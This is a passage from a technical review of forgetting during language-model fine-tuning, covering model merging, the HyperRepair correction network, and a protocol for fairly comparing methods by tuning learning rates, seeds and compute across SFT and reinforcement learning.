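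Harmon and colleagues merged three 7-billion-parameter models with their base checkpoints, along a straight line and along an arc, and counted the answers lost and gained relative to the fine-tuned model. Even a small share of the base model lowered Qwen2.5-Coder's performance, and the damage to OpenThinker3 was severe. OpenThinker, an earlier model in the same series, improved slightly overall but still lost a moderate number of answers. Harmon and colleagues conclude that merging doesn't reliably reduce forgetting.

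These models were a difficult test for merging, however, because fine-tuning had done them little harm on average. OpenThinker3 had gained more answers than it had lost, and the Qwen coding models had lost only slightly more than they gained. Moving them back towards the base model could therefore undo many gains while repairing few losses. When the merged model is compared with the fine-tuned model, losing an answer learned during fine-tuning also counts as forgetting. This makes the other two results less surprising, but it doesn't explain the severe damage to OpenThinker3.

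Thede and colleagues found a steadier trade-off when they used TIES for merging, keeping only the largest 10 percent of the changes from SFT on legal data. As they gave the fine-tuned weights more influence, the models did better on legal tasks and lost more of their other abilities. They conclude that merging, like LoRA, can't separate learning from forgetting.

SFT often produced only small legal gains for merging to preserve. On LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, it improved the 14B Qwen model by 1.2 percent, the 12B Gemma model by 1.5 percent and the 8B Llama model by 9.6 percent. Only the Llama gain is large enough to give much indication of whether merging restores old abilities faster than it loses new ones. We should also expect a trade-off from any method controlled by a single setting. To judge merging, we need to know whether it retains more of the original abilities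 than other methods do for the same gain, and finding a trade-off doesn't settle that.

### Does drift explain the failures?

Harmon and colleagues suggest that merging failed because their models had drifted further from their starting weights than the models in most merging research. They also point out that they merged two models, while earlier studies often merged eight or more. They didn't test either explanation.

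The recommendation experiments give the drift account some support. Across checkpoints from one Soup-to-Go run, text scores were lower when more weights had changed sign. He and colleagues found a related pattern when merging specialists: the best methods preserved up to about 80 percent of the specialists' performance with small pretrained models, but more than 90 percent with instruction-tuned ones. They suggest that specialists trained from an instruction-tuned model share more of their training and so stay closer together. But larger pretrained models also passed 90 percent, so the extra shared training isn't necessary for a good merge.

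Thomson is a problem for the simplest version of the account. Chen and colleagues multiplied learning rate by number of tokens to estimate how far training moves the weights. The runs with high values, whose weights should have moved furthest, produced the best merged models.

Training length alone doesn't explain the difference either. At the batch size of Thomson's main runs, 200 billion tokens take about 48,000 steps, nearly the same as the 50,000 steps after which interpolation failed for the recommendation model. But the learning rate peaked at 2 × 10⁻⁵ for Thomson and 0.02 for the recommendation model. The recommendation model may well have moved much further relative to its size, although we can't convert that factor of 1,000 directly into distance because optimizers scale their steps differently.

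The training data also differed. Thomson trained on ordinary documents with replay mixed in, which kept the old abilities in use. The recommendation model trained on sequences of product codes, so its training did nothing to preserve its ability to write.

Further training after the merge is probably the other important difference. Thomson's merged checkpoints went through preference training or reinforcement learning before their final evaluation, which could have repaired abilities that the merge only partly restored. ORBIT also trains after every merge. In the experiments where merging did harm or produced only a trade-off, the merged model had no further training. This fits the idea that merging provides a good starting point for further training, even when the merged model itself performs poorly. Testing the same merged checkpoints before and after a short training run would show how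 much of the benefit depends on that run.

Drift may still explain why some mixtures collapse. The quadratic approximation predicts a gradual trade-off when the change is small, as Thede and colleagues saw after a single epoch on 60,000 examples. It doesn't apply to two models that are far apart, and the weights between them may be worse than both. Measuring the old and new losses at several values of λ would test this directly. If some mixture does worse on both tasks than either of the models being merged, the interpolation has crossed a region of bad weights, and a different λ near the middle is unlikely to help.

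### A correction that depends on the prompt

Interpolation uses the same λ for every prompt. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HyperRepair*, instead leave the fine-tuned model unchanged and add a small side network, equal to about 0.13 percent of its size. The side network reads the model's internal activations and computes a correction c. A gate g(x) between 0 and 1 decides how much of it to use:

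repaired final state = fine-tuned final state + g(x) c

The gate should open on general prompts and close on prompts from the target domain. When it is fully closed, the model gives exactly the same predictions as before the repair.

A second network, called a hypernetwork, writes the weights of the side network, so that a newly fine-tuned model needs no repair training of its own. The procedure is:

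1. Train LoRA models in several domains from the same base model.
2. Train a side network for each, using general questions with answers, and domain prompts without answers to teach the gate when to close.
3. Run 150 general prompts through each fine-tuned model and the base model, and record the average difference in activations at every layer. This record is the model's "fingerprint".
4. Train the hypernetwork to turn a fingerprint into a working side network.
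5. For a model from a new domain, compute its fingerprint and let the hypernetwork generate the repair.

Tang and colleagues trained on nine domains and tested the result on the other three: sorting contract clauses by topic, recognizing the intent of voice commands, and answering questions that require reasoning over a passage. The table shows the average score on 15 general benchmarks across these three domains. I calculated the first two rows from the published scores.

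| Model | Qwen2.5, 7B | Llama 3.1, 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 63.3 | 57.1 |
| After LoRA | 54.0 | 45.3 |
| Best rival method | 57.0 | 48.7 |
| HyperRepair | 61.2 | 51.2 |

Models repaired with HyperRepair reached 93.4 percent of the starting models' general score and kept 99.5 percent of the fine-tuned models' score in the target domains. The fine-tuned models already had about 83 percent of the general score before repair, so the repair added only about 10 percentage points. It recovered roughly three quarters of the loss on Qwen and half of it on Llama.

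Some abilities had clearly not disappeared. After training on voice commands, Qwen scored 0 on competition maths. The repair raised its score to 35.8, close to the starting model's 39.3. The model could hardly have learned that much maths from such a small correction, so most of that loss was probably spurious.

But the side network also learns from labelled general questions, so it can improve a model beyond its original ability as well as repair it. On the passage questions, the repaired Qwen model averaged 66.7 on the general benchmarks, compared with 63.3 before fine-tuning. So part of the measured recovery may come from the model learning how to answer such tests. Most of the benefit also doesn't depend on the fingerprint. Giving every Qwen model the same side network lowered the general score by only 2.2 points, while the full repair added about 7.

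The rival methods were FAPM, which prunes changes that seem to cause forgetting, and two methods that alter the fine-tuning itself. Unfortunately, the main comparison leaves out plain interpolation. All the models used LoRA, so multiplying the adapter by a few values of λ would have taken almost no extra work. When the gate was always open, Qwen's general score rose and its domain score fell, so the gate does help avoid the trade-off that a single λ imposes. But the gate has to classify which prompts belong to the target domain, and this will be harder when a request mixes specialist and general work.

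### Does merging beat a lower learning rate or an earlier stop?

Merging is only worthwhile if training more gently wouldn't give the same result. In the two-weight model from the first section, gentler training does give the same result. Training moves those weights in a straight line, so stopping halfway is the same as averaging the original and fully trained weights.

In a larger network, the path that the weights follow during fine-tuning can bend. Suppose fine-tuning changes the weights in two directions and learns one ten times as fast as the other. When the slow direction has covered 20 percent of its distance, the fast one has covered 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 percent. Training to the end and merging at λ = 0.2 gives 20 percent of both. Merging is therefore much better than stopping early if the fast direction causes most of the forgetting and the slow one contains the knowledge we want, but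 worse if their roles are reversed.

Of the studies discussed here, only Thomson compares merging with both a lower learning rate and shorter training. It includes unmerged checkpoints at every learning rate and training length, and strong training followed by merging at a low λ beat these checkpoints in the target domain and on general tests. This is good evidence that merging can do more than undo some of the training. However, it comes from continued pretraining on billions of tokens followed by extensive post-training, so we can't infer from it what would happen in an ordinary fine-tuning run on a few thousand examples.

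The recommendation experiments nearly provide a second comparison. In one run, Verma and colleagues limited the straight-line distance between the two sets of weights to 500, instead of limiting the number of changed signs. The text score fell to 15.8, about as low as after ordinary fine-tuning, and the ten suggestions included the next product 2.6 percent of the time. A limit of 0.75 percent on changed signs gave the same recommendation score but a text score of 29.0. If merging rarely or never happened in the run with the limit of 500, a learning rate of 0.001 wasn't enough to protect the model's text abilities, and merging was mostly responsible for preserving them in the other run. A run at that rate with no merging would settle the question.

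The merging experiments on ordinary SFT don't compare merging with training at small learning rates and batch sizes, which removed most of the forgetting in Joshi and colleagues' experiments. A model trained that way may have lost little that merging could restore. Merging could still help someone who has the fine-tuned weights but can't repeat the training.

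## How can methods be compared fairly when one learns less than another?

A fair comparison either measures forgetting at equal gain or compares the methods' whole frontiers (the best retention each method achieves at each level of gain), with settings chosen separately for each method. A learning rate of zero leaves the model unchanged, so every frontier starts at the same point, with no gain and no forgetting. The methods differ in how much retention falls as the gain rises.

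Let s stand for one choice of settings for a method M, such as a learning rate, a batch size and a number of epochs. Write G(M, s) for the gain of a run with those settings and R(M, s) for the change in the model's average score on prior abilities, so that −R is the average drop. To compare two methods at a gain of 15 points, for example, we take each method's runs that gained at least 15 and see which method has the run with the highest R. If the same method wins at every level of gain, the choice is easy. Often each method wins at some levels, or one never reaches the gains that the other does, and then the better method depends on what the developer needs.

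### Three ways to pick a run

Many papers report one run per method instead of a frontier, so the researchers need a rule for picking it. The usual rule takes the run with the highest target score. Joshi and colleagues propose two alternatives. One picks the settings with the highest sum:

maximize G(M, s) + R(M, s)

The other sets a forgetting budget ε and picks the highest gain within it:

maximize G(M, s), subject to −R(M, s) ≤ ε

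The three rules can give different winners from the same runs. In this invented example, the starting model scores 40 on the target task and 70 on prior abilities.

| Method | Target score | Prior abilities | Gain | Drop | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62 | 60 | 22 | 10 | 12 |
| A | 61 | 68 | 21 | 2 | 19 |
| A | 50 | 70 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| B | 58 | 69.5 | 18 | 0.5 | 17.5 |
| B | 55 | 70 | 15 | 0 | 15 |
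| B | 45 | 70 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

If we go by target score alone, we compare A's run at 62 with B's at 58. A looks destructive, because it lost 10 points of prior ability and B lost only half a point. If we go by the sum, we pick A's run at 61, and A wins by 19 to 17.5. With a budget of 1 point, A's only qualifying run is the one at 50, so B wins with a gain of 18 against 10.

The frontiers explain the disagreement, because A is better when a drop of 2 points is acceptable, but B is better when the limit is 1. A's most destructive run gained only one point more than its run at 61, so it is weak evidence of what A can do.

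### Weaknesses of the rules

Picking settings by target score works badly because many settings reach nearly the same score but can differ a lot in forgetting, so the choice between them is almost arbitrary. When Joshi and colleagues picked the SFT settings for chemistry by target score instead of by the sum, the gain grew by 2.2 points and the drop grew by 7.1.

The sum treats a point of gain as worth a point of average retention, which is a value judgment. In the example, A is better only if a point of average retention is worth less than two points of gain. Averaging also gives each prior ability less weight than the target task. With nine prior abilities, a 9-point loss in one lowers the average by 1 point, so a 2-point gain on the target task would more than offset it.

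A budget is easier to explain to a developer, but a small change in ε can change the result. In the experiments by Joshi and colleagues, the self-distillation method SDFT gained far more than SFT on the bar examination at a budget of 3 points, but at 2 points it led only 8.6 to 7.3. On chemistry, SFT led 34.6 to 31.2 at a budget of 2 points, and the two were about equal at 3.

It's also hard to measure a drop precisely enough to enforce a small budget. The validation sets in that study contain about 3,300 questions on prior abilities. If a tenth of the answers change from right to wrong or from wrong to right, the choice of questions alone gives the average drop a standard error of about 0.6 points.

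Both newer rules depend on which tests go into the average. Suppose we double the number of tests in the invented example by adding some that neither method affects. Every average drop halves, so the drop for A's run at 61 is now 1 point, which fits the budget. A then wins by 21 to 18, although neither model has changed.

Because of these weaknesses, researchers who have to report single runs should give results for several budgets. If the same method wins at 1, 2 and 5 points, the exact budget doesn't matter much.

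### What published comparisons control

Few papers on adapter methods document the controls that such a comparison needs. Li and colleagues reviewed the papers behind the methods in Hugging Face PEFT, a widely used software library for training adapters. Of the 70 papers they identified, 64 compare a new method with a trained baseline. They looked for four controls:

| Control | Documented | Every comparison fails | Unclear |
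|---|---|---|---|
| Comparable conditions | 25 | 10 | 29 |
| Learning rates tried are listed for both methods | 13 | 0 | 51 |
| Both methods trained more than once, with uncertainty reported | 9 | 5 | 50 |
| Learning rate chosen for each method on validation data | 7 | 4 | 53 |

Nearly all the papers used the same starting model and data for both methods. "Comparable conditions" also requires similar amounts of training, the same adapted parts of the network and similar numbers of trained parameters. Only 25 papers showed that they met all these requirements. No comparison had all four controls. Seven papers chose the learning rate on validation data, and only four of them clearly used different data for the reported scores.

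Researchers whose papers were rated "unclear" may have applied the control without saying so. But the review was lenient, because a paper needed only one adequate comparison to count. Li and colleagues compared two AI-assisted readings of the sources and checked the original papers where the readings disagreed, but they warn that both readings could contain the same errors.

Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) also happened to survey 64 papers in *Learning Rate Matters*. They chose papers on LoRA variants from major conferences and journals, plus ten preprints, and considered only experiments on text-generating language models with ordinary LoRA as a baseline. Forty-six of the papers, including those that introduced DoRA, PiSSA, MiLoRA and HRA, tried fewer than three learning rates for that baseline. Only one paper varied learning rate, batch size and rank.

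The library review also covers image models and other kinds of network, and only 40 of its 64 papers contain the kind of comparison that Lee and colleagues surveyed. The two lists may well overlap, but Li and colleagues say the percentages can't be compared directly because the selection and definitions differ. Neither survey focused on studies of forgetting, or on comparisons between SFT and reinforcement learning.

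### How one shared learning rate can create a winner

Lee and colleagues then tested whether the missing tuning matters. They compared LoRA with up to nine variants on models of 0.6 to 13 billion parameters, trying up to 16 learning rates for each method. At each method's best learning rate, scores were usually within one or two points of one another. On Qwen3-0.6B, all ten methods scored within 0.84 points of one another on maths.

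The methods needed different rates, however. These are maths scores for Gemma-3-1B at a batch size of 64, in percent:

| Learning rate | LoRA | PiSSA |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.1 | 13.7 |
| 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 13.2 | 18.1 |
| 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 17.5 | 20.7 |
| 6.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 20.5 | 19.1 |
| 1.1 × 10⁻³ | 19.8 | 15.5 |

With a learning rate of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ for both methods, PiSSA is almost 5 points ahead of LoRA, but at 1.1 × 10⁻³ it is more than 4 points behind. When each method uses its best learning rate, the difference is 0.2 points, well within the variation between training runs.

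Lee and colleagues explain the different best learning rates by curvature, which is how sharply the loss bends around the current weights. For a single weight w with loss (h/2)w², where h is the curvature, a gradient step with learning rate η turns w into (1 − ηh)w. Training reaches the minimum in one step if η = 1/h and diverges if η is above 2/h, so when the curvature is ten times as high, the best learning rate is a tenth as high. On Qwen3-0.6B, PiSSA's highest curvature at the start of training was about ten times LoRA's, and its best learning rate was about a tenth of LoRA's.

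Lee and colleagues measured only target scores, and they acknowledge that some variants may forget less than others. Earlier experiments by Li and colleagues showed that methods with similar scores can differ several-fold in forgetting. A shared learning rate is an even bigger problem when comparing forgetting, since it can leave one method undertrained and cause severe forgetting in another.

### A protocol for a fair comparison

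The steps below are in the order in which a researcher would take them.

1. **Choose the tests before training.** The starting model needs room to improve on the target task. Otherwise every method learns little and seems to forget little, as Joshi and colleagues point out. The tests of prior abilities should include some that require written answers as well as multiple choice, because the two can react very differently to fine-tuning. Researchers who choose the tests after seeing the results may favour one method without meaning to.

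2. **Separate validation data from test data.** Use the validation questions to pick settings and the test questions to report results. Picking the best of many noisy scores makes a method look better than it is. If 21 settings are equally good and each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of them will look about 1.9 points too good on average. With 42 settings, the figure is about 2.2. Joshi and colleagues split their 507 chemistry questions into 100 for validation and 407 for testing. The tool-use test was too small to split, so they used the same questions for both purposes.

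3. **Search the learning rate and batch size for each method.** The learning rate deserves most of the effort. When Lee and colleagues fixed PiSSA's rate at 2 × 10⁻⁵ on Gemma and varied only the batch size, the best score was 16.1 percent. When they varied the rate instead, they reached about 20.6 percent at each of three batch sizes. The best rate also tends to rise with the batch size, so a rate found at one batch size may be wrong at another. If the best rate lies at the edge of the range, the range is too narrow. Each method should get a similar number of trials. SDFT had twice as many as SFT in the study by Joshi and colleagues, because it has an extra setting.

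4. **Match the data and compute, or report the difference.** Both methods should start from the same model and see the same examples equally often. For adapters, Li and colleagues count two budgets as comparable if the numbers of trained parameters are within 10 percent of each other. Equal rank isn't enough, because two methods can train different numbers of parameters at the same rank. The number of updates belongs in the report as well.

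5. **Train with several random seeds.** If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between two averages of three runs has a standard error of 0.8 points. A lead of one point then means little. The uncertainty should come from repeated training, because testing one trained model many times doesn't show how much another run would differ.

6. **Plot the frontiers with their uncertainty.** Each point should be the average over seeds for one choice of settings, with error bars for both gain and retention. To show how certain the frontier itself is, one can repeatedly draw random samples of the seeds and test questions and recompute it each time. Li and colleagues plotted about 90 averaged settings for each of their two language models in this way. PiSSA contributed no point to the combined frontier on either model, which is stronger evidence against it than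 one poor run would be. Trying more settings tends to push a method's frontier outwards, so the number of settings also matters. Shenfeld and colleagues tried 80 for SFT and only ten for reinforcement learning, which should have helped SFT, but reinforcement learning still came out ahead.

7. **Look at each ability separately.** After bar examination training, the 7B model's average drop was larger with SFT than with SDFT at the settings with the best sums. Maths accounts for much of that gap, falling by 19.4 points with SFT and 2.3 with SDFT. Instruction following fell by about 23 points with both methods. A developer who mainly needs instruction following would therefore gain nothing in retention from switching to SDFT, even though its average drop is about half as large.

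### Making the search cheaper

Testing every trained model on nine prior abilities takes a lot of computing time. Joshi and colleagues estimate that their whole study took about 3,000 GPU hours. They looked for a warning sign of forgetting that wouldn't require testing old abilities, but neither the training loss nor the distance the weights moved worked. They then reanalysed their finished runs to try two ways of saving effort.

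The first is to validate on fewer abilities. Most prior abilities rose and fell together across their chemistry runs, so they checked whether testing three of the nine would lead to the same choice of settings as the full suite. Of the 84 possible sets of three, 23 did for both SFT and SDFT. They kept one of these, which covers general knowledge (MMLU), competition maths (MATH) and refusal of harmful requests (WildGuardTest). It also led to the same settings as the full suite for tool use and the bar examination.

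This wasn't just a lucky set. Twelve of the 23 sets led to the same choices as the full suite on both other tasks, and choosing with any of the others lowered the sum by at most 1.4 points. But finding a suitable set took a full search on one task, and the set may not carry over to a different model family or kind of training. Three tests also don't measure the other six abilities, so the final models still need to be tested on the full suite.

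The second shortcut is to train fewer models:

1. Start with the smallest batch size and the middle learning rate.
2. If the average drop is more than 2 points, try the middle of the lower rates. Otherwise, try the middle of the higher ones. Continue until no rates remain.
3. Take the run with the highest sum and repeat it with the next larger batch size. If the sum improves, search the learning rates again at that size. Otherwise, stop.

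With seven learning rates, this takes three runs to find a rate and one to check the batch size, while the full search takes 21. The shorter search found SFT settings as good as those from the full search on chemistry and tool use, but on the bar examination the sum was 2.7 points lower.

On the bar examination, the full search picked a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, which gave the best sum despite a drop of 9.9 points. The shortcut starts at 3 × 10⁻⁵ and would have tried 5 × 10⁻⁵ next if the first drop had been small enough, but it must have moved to lower rates instead. The shortcut therefore works well when good settings cause little forgetting, but it can miss the best sum when learning the task causes substantial forgetting. A developer with a strict limit on forgetting might still prefer the shortcut's choice.

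### What SFT and reinforcement learning can't share

The protocol is harder to follow when comparing SFT with reinforcement learning, because the two can't learn from the same information. Even when both use the same prompts, as in the experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues, only SFT gets written answers, which can teach facts and methods the model didn't have.

Running SFT on answers from the model trained with reinforcement learning removes part of this difference, but SFT's compute total should then include the compute used for the reinforcement learning.

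Compute is hard to match too. In the GRPO runs by Joshi and colleagues, the model wrote five answers to each prompt in each of two epochs. Suppose each answer has 500 tokens. By a common estimate, writing a token takes about 2 arithmetic operations per weight and training on it takes about 6. For each prompt, the cost per weight is then

SFT: 2 × 500 × 6 = 6,000

GRPO: 2 × 5 × 500 × (2 + 6) = 40,000

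GRPO therefore takes almost seven times as much compute as SFT here. But if a 70-billion-parameter model first has to write the SFT answers for an 8-billion-parameter one, that adds about 8,750 to the compute for SFT. GRPO then takes less than three times as much. Whether to include this addition depends on whether the answers already exist.

Using the same learning rate doesn't make the training equal either, partly because the schedule also matters. Joshi and colleagues kept the rate constant for GRPO but used cosine decay for SFT. With the same peak rate and number of updates, the weights can move roughly twice as far in total under a constant schedule as under cosine decay. Tuning the rate separately for each method is therefore better than using the same value for all of them.

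No single comparison can equalize everything, so it makes sense to report two. One gives both methods the same prompts and number of epochs, which suits a developer with a limited supply of prompts. The other gives both the same total compute, including the compute used to search for settings. If a GRPO run uses seven times as much compute as an SFT run, a developer could try 21 SFT settings with the compute needed for three GRPO runs. The larger search helps SFT, but a method that works well at most settings may need only three runs. Li and colleagues note that high costs often prevent researchers from repeating reinforcement learning runs, so researchers should state how many seeds they used for each method.

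In either case, readers need the following information:

- where the SFT answers came from and how the researchers filtered them
- how many answers the model wrote per prompt, and the limit on their length
- how many tokens each method generated and trained on, and how many updates it made
- how many settings and seeds the researchers tried
- the total computing time, with and without testing

The last item can change how methods compare. SDFT used about 1.9 times as much compute as SFT for training alone, but only 1.3 times as much when Joshi and colleagues included the testing that both methods need.
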